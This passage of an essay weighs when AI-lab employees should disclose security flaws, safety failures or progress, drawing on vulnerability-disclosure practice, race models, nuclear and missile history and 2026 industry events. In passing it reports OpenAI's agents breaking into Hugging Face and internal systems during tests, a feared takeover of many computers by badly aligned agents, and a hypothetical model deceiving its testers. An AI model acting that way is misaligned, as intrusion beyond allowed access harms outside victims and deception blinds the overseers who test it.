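Defenders may also be slow to respond to a warning. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 citations in 16 papers that organise the field's knowledge, and found 1.24 papers on attacking AI systems for every one on defending them. In another 21 surveys, the average ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15. These counts are weak evidence, since one good defence can stop many attacks, but they suggest that publishing an attack does not reliably produce a fix.

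Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction between software and AI is therefore less useful than it was. It matters more whether one organisation can install the fix everywhere. Here is how their questions apply to weaknesses that a lab insider might know about.

| Weakness | Is there a fix? | How the fix spreads | Harm from publishing the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the lab's own servers | Usually | At once | Severe before the fix, slight after it |
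| Flaw in an app on users' devices | Usually | As users update | Continues until most have updated |
| Gap in the safeguards of a model the lab hosts | Often a partial one | At once | Depends on how much the fix covers |
| The same gap in an open-weight model | Rarely, for copies already downloaded | Hardly at all | Lasting |
| Defences too weak to stop a foreign state | Only through years of costly work | Lab by lab | Lasting |

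Stolen model weights complicate the top row because a lab cannot recover them by fixing the weakness that let someone copy them. Even a one-day delay between publication and repair may therefore be too long.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Computer security has a standard procedure that gives defenders time to act before attackers learn anything. It has four steps.

1. The person who finds a flaw tells the owner of the system privately, with enough detail for the owner's engineers to reproduce it.
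2. The finder sets a deadline or agrees one with the owner. Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters, normally allows 90 days, and much less if attackers are already using the flaw.
3. The owner writes a fix and distributes it.
4. The finder publishes an account of the flaw, ideally once most users have the fix. If the deadline passes and the owner has done nothing, the finder may publish anyway.

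The deadline exists because some owners ignore private reports. In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Its staff evidently think they can usually reveal that an unrepaired weakness exists without helping attackers much. The labs themselves are making repairs privately before publication. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies were restricting access to cryptographic research while they upgraded their own systems.

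A lab can act very quickly on a private warning. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a problem on platforms its contractors used. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It published an account that August. If the outsider had posted the flaw publicly, many more people could have used it in those 90 minutes.

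An employee should nearly always start with private notice here too, since the lab is usually the only organisation that can fix the weakness. But the notice needs a safe channel, because a detailed report posted in a busy internal channel may reach an attacker. Intruders have reached the places where staff discuss their work, at OpenAI in 2023 and at Anthropic in October 2026, when security testers got into Anthropic's Slack workspace through flaws in other companies' products (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*). The lab's own models are also a concern. OpenAI says that during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, its agents also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure.

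The deadline is harder to reproduce because an employee who publishes when time runs out, unlike an independent researcher, breaks a confidentiality agreement and risks dismissal or a lawsuit. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would give employees another way to put pressure on the company. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill would protect reports of security vulnerabilities that could let foreign countries or others steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. The protection would cover reports to government officials or inside the company, but not to the media. An employee could then tell managers that they would report a flaw to an official if it wasn't fixed within 90 days, and nobody outside the company and the government would learn how to exploit it.

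If the lab refuses to fix the flaw, publishing the details is a poor last resort. A software company fears such publication because its customers may leave. But when thieves take a dangerous model, many of the victims may be people who never dealt with the lab. An employee who publishes the details to punish the managers endangers those people. The employee can instead disclose that the lab refused to fix the flaw, how serious it is, when managers learned of it, and who decided to leave it open. Those facts would embarrass the lab enough to put pressure on it and would help a thief very little.

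Other weaknesses have no quick fix. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what staff can see. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) notes that these steps could also slow the development of models. No company could finish them in 90 days, so the details would still be unsafe to publish when a 90-day disclosure deadline expired, but a warning about the general state of security does not have to wait for the fixes.

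### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed it in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. The Star reprinted the article as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

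The executives reportedly saw no need for a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private person without known links to any foreign state. Neither reason concerned the risk of helping attackers. The executives may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI was better placed to check, and a confidential report to the FBI would not have given other hackers any information.

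A public announcement in April 2023 could have done harm if the security hole was still open. Once OpenAI had closed it, an announcement would have revealed roughly what became public in 2024: someone had broken into the company's messaging systems and read discussions of unreleased technology. Other labs could have used this to check their own messaging systems and warn staff about what they wrote there. It would have helped attackers much less, since the hacker already knew it and others could assume that employees discuss their work online.

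By July 2024 at least fifteen months had passed, and the article contained no instructions. There is no public evidence that it helped anyone attack OpenAI. Outsiders did learn from it that some employees doubted how seriously the company took security.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

One of those employees was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to a few colleagues and some of the company's leaders, most of whom called it helpful. After what he described as a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

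Aschenbrenner said the leadership was very unhappy that he had gone to the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

When OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that it had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what they had leaked. According to Aschenbrenner, the alleged leak was a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that sharing ideas like this was normal at the company. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028.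 He replied that the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon, as Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* also recounts. He said OpenAI told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not already received a warning over the memo.

OpenAI denies that he lost his job because of the memo. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. NDTV reported a similar denial, which covered the concerns he had raised both internally and with the board.

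The public record does not settle the matter, since neither the warning nor a dismissal letter is public and each side has a reason to favour its own version. Aschenbrenner himself says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming when it investigated the leak.

It is also unclear which incident prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board. The New York Times linked the memo to the 2023 intrusion, but he did not name the incident in the interview. The dates do not fit that link well, since OpenAI told staff about the intrusion in April 2023 and did not announce the superalignment team until that July.

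The information hazard was tiny whichever account is right. Directors oversee the company and have a duty to keep its secrets, so the memo could have helped an attacker only if a director had leaked it or been hacked. Aschenbrenner later criticised OpenAI's security in public, but only in general terms, and he described no way to defeat it. If the company did punish him for going to the board, it penalised one of the safest disclosures he could make and gave other worried employees a reason to say nothing or to talk to a reporter instead.

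### How exposed are the labs now?

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. It cited assessments that use the research organisation RAND's five-level scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Both companies were at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A lab at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers, whom RAND designed levels 4 and 5 to protect against. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

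But Anthropic had already published much the same conclusion. In an August 2026 risk report, it said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using new chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. In notes on the report at ai.rud.is (2026), a security practitioner pointed out that Anthropic's offline monitoring also did not yet cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

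AI labs are trying to catch up on security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, while Anthropic had hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for its jobs. Better security against break-ins does not stop distillation, which doesn't require one. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models on a large scale.

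With all this in print, an employee who says only that a frontier lab could not keep out a determined foreign state gives that state practically no help. Details are more dangerous because they could help weaker attackers, even though the strongest states may already have found a way in. A lab at level 3 can stop most criminals, but many of them could follow instructions for getting past defences that they could not have beaten alone, which puts them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

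## Does revealing a lab's progress make others race harder?

A disclosure can do harm even if nobody could use it to copy a method or break into anything. Suppose an employee reveals that their lab has a model that does most of the design work on its successor. A rival that had planned three months of safety tests may cut them to three weeks for fear of falling behind. This would be a race effect. Researchers have studied such effects with mathematical models, and the arms races of the twentieth century are a rough test of those models.

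### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

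Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the stronger one leads by a gap *g*. The stronger team chooses how much safety to adopt based on how the weaker team would respond.

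1. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*.
2. By overtaking, the weaker team would get an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*, the chance that its own AI works.
3. By letting the stronger team win, it would get *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking therefore pays if *s* − *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*.

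If the stronger team takes more care than *g*/*e*, the weaker team will overtake it. Taking less care would only add risk. Since safety cannot exceed 1:

leader's safety = min(1, *g*/*e*)

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70%. A gap of 0.8 lowers the risk to 20%. If enmity is 0.5, the same gaps give risks of 40% and zero. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule for any number of teams, measuring the gap between the best two.

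They compared this case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this last case was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both teams know both |
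|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so a disaster is likely only when both happen to be weak. If both teams know both capabilities, a disaster is likely whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often. But the last row shows that when the teams are less hostile, knowing both capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

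Someone deciding whether to disclose a lab's progress may have more information than these averages reflect. For example, if enmity is 1 and a team with a capability of 1.5 knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the risk is 25%, whoever the rival is. If the rival's capability is 1.2, revealing both capabilities raises the risk to 70%. If the rival's capability is 0.7, revealing them lowers the risk to 20%.

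News of a breakthrough may also bring new competitors into the race. When enmity and maximum capability are both set to 1 and every team's capability is known, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate the model's quantities from data. They also assume that a single launch ends the race, but frontier labs release a new model every few months, and the company in second place keeps its customers. Their race model is useful for showing why a close race is dangerous and why the same disclosure can have opposite effects in different races.

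### When the better team can lose

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They wrote about states developing a dangerous military technology, but the rest of the set-up is much the same. The probability that team A beats team B is now:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × (A's score − B's score)))

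The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. When it is 0, the winner is random. As it grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with even the slightest lead wins. If two teams are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when *m* is 2, to 65% when *m* is 6, and to 88% when *m* is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing both sides' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little fear of losing. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety sharply. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, revealing capabilities was safer than keeping them private when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

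The reversal happens because teams have less reason to cut corners when luck matters more. Two teams that know they are level will cut corners if a small lead almost guarantees a win, but much less if it barely improves their chances. When capabilities are secret, a weak team suspects it is behind and takes risks to catch up. It keeps doing so as luck becomes more important, so the danger falls more slowly than it does between teams that know each other's capabilities.

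Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the losing side can cause a disaster. This is closer to the situation of frontier labs, since all of them train and use dangerous models. The race becomes more dangerous because each side takes less care. Caution still slows a side down just as much, but whether it avoids a disaster now depends partly on what the other side does.

In another version, some states mind a disaster less than others do, and a cautious state takes less care when facing a careless state than when facing another cautious one. By the same reasoning, news that a lab skips safety tests could lead its competitors to skip their own, so even a disclosure about conduct can have a race effect.

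Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the race between frontier labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and researchers are still looking for something that works, and high when they can predict what more effort will achieve. AI development partly fits both descriptions, since labs can forecast fairly well what more computing power will achieve but not which new method will succeed. Labs can test every model a competitor releases, so an insider's disclosure adds only what the company has not yet shown.

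A wide gap may not make every rival more cautious, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile competitor is willing to hold back a risky technology while it is behind. A very hostile one deploys it anyway, and the danger to everyone can fall if that competitor catches up. Telling a lab that it is far behind is therefore safest if its managers could tolerate losing.

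### Spending a lead on safety

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) discusses what would happen if labs shared more of their code, science, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected that sharing code and science, and possibly capabilities, would leave competitors closer together in the last stages before very advanced AI.

A tighter race would make it harder for the leading lab to pause. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and that developers can start only once the rest of the system works. In a tight race, a lab that stopped to build it would lose the lead to a less careful competitor. The lab would also find it harder to use safety measures that make its AI less effective. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

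How much of its lead a lab loses therefore matters for more than profits. Suppose a lab is nine months ahead and needs six of them for safety work. It can lose two months to a leak and still have enough time, but if it loses five, only four remain, and it must choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead.

But a lead protects the public only if the lab would use the extra time for safety work. If the employee's complaint is that managers refuse to delay a launch, a smaller lead removes an option the managers weren't going to use. An employee worried about this effect can consider whether the lab has ever held back a model when doing so was expensive.

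Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably good. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. Much of what a whistleblower might say about skipped tests or broken promises is information of this kind. He also noted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He called his analysis preliminary, and it concerned continuing policies of publication, which would narrow a lead far more than a single leak would.

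### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for six years, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*. After scientists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Szilard urged physicists in the United States and France to withhold results that bore on whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In April 1939, within days of the group's second paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive.

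A pact of silence needed everyone's agreement, and it failed when one group refused. Scientists in the United States began to conceal their results around 1940, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, when a bomb looked more achievable. But their silence was also informative, which made it a serious signalling hazard. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. The episode shows that secrecy can fail because a group refuses to take part or because others notice the silence, but it doesn't show how much faster Germany or the Soviet Union would have moved if everyone had gone on publishing.

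Szilard also helped to start the race he feared. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American project that followed cost 0.4% of national income in its peak year. But Germany decided against a comparable programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

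Belfield argues that the Allies' mistaken belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The decade is a guess about what would have happened without the wartime project, but the mistake is well documented. If someone in Berlin had told the Allies in the summer of 1942 that Germany was not racing, they might well have taken it for a trick, but they would have heard it before the first American chain reaction that December, when stopping was still relatively easy.

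By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb, but this made little difference to the American programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because his reason for joining had gone, and hardly anyone followed him. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The programme had started because of a false belief, but by then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

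Emery-Xu and colleagues see support for their claim about decisiveness in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had converged, funding had risen steeply, and secrecy had tightened. The Manhattan Project later carried out its first test even though Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits their model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would by itself explain the increased funding and haste. The physicists had also calculated before the test that ignition was very unlikely.

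### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik is the clearest historical example of news speeding up a race. Before October 1957, the Americans knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the US programme low priority. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik in orbit that month, the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later, following a failed attempt in December. By the mid-1960s, it was spending over 4% of the federal budget on NASA.

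Emery-Xu and colleagues would predict this when a rival turns out to be close. But Sputnik was a public triumph that anyone with a radio could follow, so it probably had a much stronger effect than a leak about an unreleased product would. Sputnik is also better evidence that news makes competitors spend more than that it makes them careless.

They point to South Africa as an example of the opposite case, in which secrecy prevents a race. It secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, and no rival responded by building its own. This is weaker evidence, because few of its neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

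In the missile race, the Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the first successful American test, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, recalled in his memoir that American intelligence in 1958 expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred such missiles within about three years. In June 1961 a new secret estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

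Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Disclosure could have removed a bad reason to hurry. But the United States had learned the truth by mid-1961 and still went on to build up to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Either its overestimate of Soviet missiles had never been the main reason for the build-up, or the plans and factories funded because of that overestimate were hard to give up after it was corrected.

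Telling the other side also carried a risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, gave a speech to let the Soviet government know that Washington no longer believed in the missile gap. Belfield says that Soviet leaders took it as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also describes the test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built, nine days after the speech, as part of the immediate response. But Khrushchev had announced the test four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech cannot have prompted it.

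When fear of a rival is unfounded, the person best placed to show this usually works for that rival. Ellsberg could not have corrected the estimates in 1958 because he believed them, and leaking them would have frightened the public even more. Similarly, an employee of one frontier lab knows little about another lab's secrets, but can correct rumours that their own lab has made a breakthrough when it hasn't.

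Others also have to believe the correction. In 1969 President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union assumed the Americans would cheat and, partly for that reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A lab's denial that it has made a breakthrough may be just as unconvincing. An employee who contradicts the company's boasts at some personal sacrifice is easier to believe.

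### News of a danger

The race models deal with what teams know about one another's capabilities, while safety whistleblowers mostly want people to know that the technology is more dangerous than they think. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider the effect of learning this, since every team in their model already knows how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. But Emery-Xu and colleagues show that races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as participants come to regard a disaster as worse.

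A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose a warning convinces both teams that a disaster would be worse than they had assumed, so that they value it at −1 instead of 0. Overtaking now looks less attractive to the weaker team because it raises the chance of a disaster they consider worse, so the leader can take twice as much care before the rival tries to overtake. The table again uses the team with a capability of 1.5 and enmity of 1.

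| What both teams learn | Risk with a close rival (gap of 0.3) | Risk with a distant rival (gap of 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 25% | 25% |
| Each other's capabilities | 70% | 20% |
| That a disaster would be worse | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 40% | 0% |

If the rival is close, a warning about the danger alone removes the risk, but a warning that also reveals how close the race is leaves the risk higher than before anyone spoke. The exact numbers depend on assumptions chosen for illustration. Either way, an employee who wants to report that a model deceives its testers should avoid revealing how far ahead of its competitors the model is. This is sometimes impossible because the danger is the capability itself, as with a model that can break into hospital networks.

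People may also respond to a warning by racing harder. When they learn that a technology is dangerous, they also learn that it is powerful, which can make them keener to have it first. Einstein and Szilard's letter warned the United States about atomic weapons, and the country responded by building them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

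On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, were among those who agreed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

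At least one revelation therefore mattered to Amodei, by his account. The public learned about the break-in because it had an outside victim and because the evaluator METR published an investigation, which Amodei's essay links to. No insider had to break a confidentiality agreement. His other reason was something he could observe inside his own company. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he again called the speed of progress a warning sign. He did not give the Astra report as a reason, though it had appeared earlier that month.

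Public warnings by insiders may also have had some influence. A few days before the essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. The timing is suggestive, but Amodei did not give the resignation as a reason. There is better evidence that the employees' statement influenced him, because his essay linked to it and used its title as the name of his goal. A caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) noted that the statement followed an OpenAI security incident. Neither the statement nor Coxon's accusation, as reported, gave competitors any technical help.

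A more cynical explanation is that slowing down suited Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains if everyone slows at once, because it can take more care and stay in front. Amodei presented coordination as a way to do safety work without giving up a commercial advantage. Self-interest doesn't explain as well why companies that were behind also agreed, though they gave up very little by agreeing in public.

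His first reason also disclosed progress, since he said that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, including at Anthropic. Competitors responded publicly by endorsing restraint, which suggests that such news doesn't always make them race harder, though it is harder to know what they did in private. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) called putting the agreement into practice the harder part, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

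By November, outsiders' access had changed more clearly than the speed of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access much like an employee's. He proposed legislation that would, among other things, limit how far AI could speed up its own development, but he still thought that stopping or pausing altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If so, a leading lab's own product launches probably do more to make others race than an occasional leak does.

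A lab that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut corners, but if the labs had agreed to slow down, each would need to know what the others were doing, because it would hold back only if it could see that they were holding back too. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. Armstrong and colleagues, who found that secrecy could make a race safer, also warned that it could make it harder to build the trust such an agreement requires. *The IAEA Solution* describes a related bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for its rival's restraint. When the rewards of winning are high, that bargain works only for certain sizes of gap between the two, so they have to know roughly how far apart they are. An employee who exposed a lab for secretly breaking its promise to slow down might provoke the other labs into speeding up again,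 but without employees willing to do that, the labs would have little reason to trust such a promise.

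## How strong are the national-security arguments for silence?

In December 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but kept the details secret. Researchers at the two labs had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

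Secrecy about a possible method for breaking encryption looks sensible. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign state with the same method might break it before banks and governments had switched to newer systems. But officials and executives also invoke national security to protect secrets that nobody could use in this way. They combine four arguments, which need separate answers.

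### Foreign spies would profit from any leak

A foreign intelligence agency, unlike a rival company, can combine leaked facts with stolen ones, give the results to its own country's labs and ignore American lawsuits. An employee cannot warn the American public without also informing foreign agencies, which read the same newspapers. On this argument, any leak helps hostile states, whatever the leaker intended.

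The labs have good reason to worry about spies. In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, accusing him of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a state, and has pleaded not guilty.

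The labs have also been hiring more counterintelligence staff. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites data from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. This evidence shows that the companies are worried about theft, but it doesn't measure how much has been stolen.

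A leak does not necessarily help a foreign state. A state that already has an agent inside a lab learns little from a newspaper beyond confirmation of what the agent reported. A state without one learns more, but may lack the chips or researchers to use the secret. Widely shared secrets are also hard to keep. Conjecture, a London AI company, noted in the secrecy policy it published in 2022 that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is only 21%. This calculation assumes that people's lapses are independent, which they may not be. Still, a capable state may already have the secret, in which case the leak gives away no head start.

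But spies want more than code. An employee who reveals that a lab will delay its next model by six months tells foreign governments something useful about the lab's plans, even if they meant to expose a quarrel among managers. Disclosures about conduct are safest when they concern the past.

Espionage also makes whistleblowing harder for honest employees. In an access log, an employee who copies files for a regulator looks much like one who copies them for a spy, and Anthropic's "internal risk" staff have to investigate both.

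### A national lead makes everyone safer

The country that leads in AI will probably discover new dangers first. If it is a democracy, it can repair its defences, warn its allies and bargain over limits from a position of strength, while journalists and courts watch what its labs do. If an authoritarian state overtakes it, the people in that state's labs may not be free to warn anyone. On this view, a leak that narrows the democracy's lead endangers the people the leaker hopes to protect. After the OpenAI arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called winning the race "a national security prerogative".

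The cryptography findings are good evidence for this argument. Because American labs found the weaknesses first and reported them, the NSA could urge everyone to move to safer systems before any known attack. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. The cryptographer Nick Sullivan thinks keeping the details secret for a while gives defenders time, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

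But such a lead may not last long. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wants the companies to publish, predicts that other researchers will soon reproduce the findings with unrestricted AI, if they haven't already. The labs accept part of his premise. They wrote in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The public also benefits from a lead only if the leading state uses it to protect people. The NSA secures American communications, but it also breaks other countries' codes, so it has a reason to keep some software flaws secret. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying and didn't tell Microsoft until someone stole its tools. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. A month later, attackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used one of the tools to lock computers in about 150 countries,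 and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not yet installed it.

The NSA behaved better in 2026, when it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. But it now wants to see important AI code-breaking results before anyone else, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the agency used that early access to repair flaws or exploit them.

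A national lead does not protect people from the leading lab. If a lab in California trains a model that deceives its testers, Californians are in danger however far behind China is. An employee who discloses the deception but not the training method reduces the country's lead very little.

### One harmless fact may complete the picture

A fact that seems harmless to an insider may be useful to an adversary who already holds related facts. Intelligence agencies call this the mosaic argument. A US appeals court accepted the argument in 1972 when it restrained Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, from publishing classified material. The judges reasoned that something trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to a person with a broad view of the subject.

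People do piece secrets together this way. Flyorov did it from the gaps in American physics journals, and outsiders did it from Pachocki's remark about Astra's depth. In December 2026, cryptographers were already guessing which widely used method the labs had weakened, although neither company had named one.

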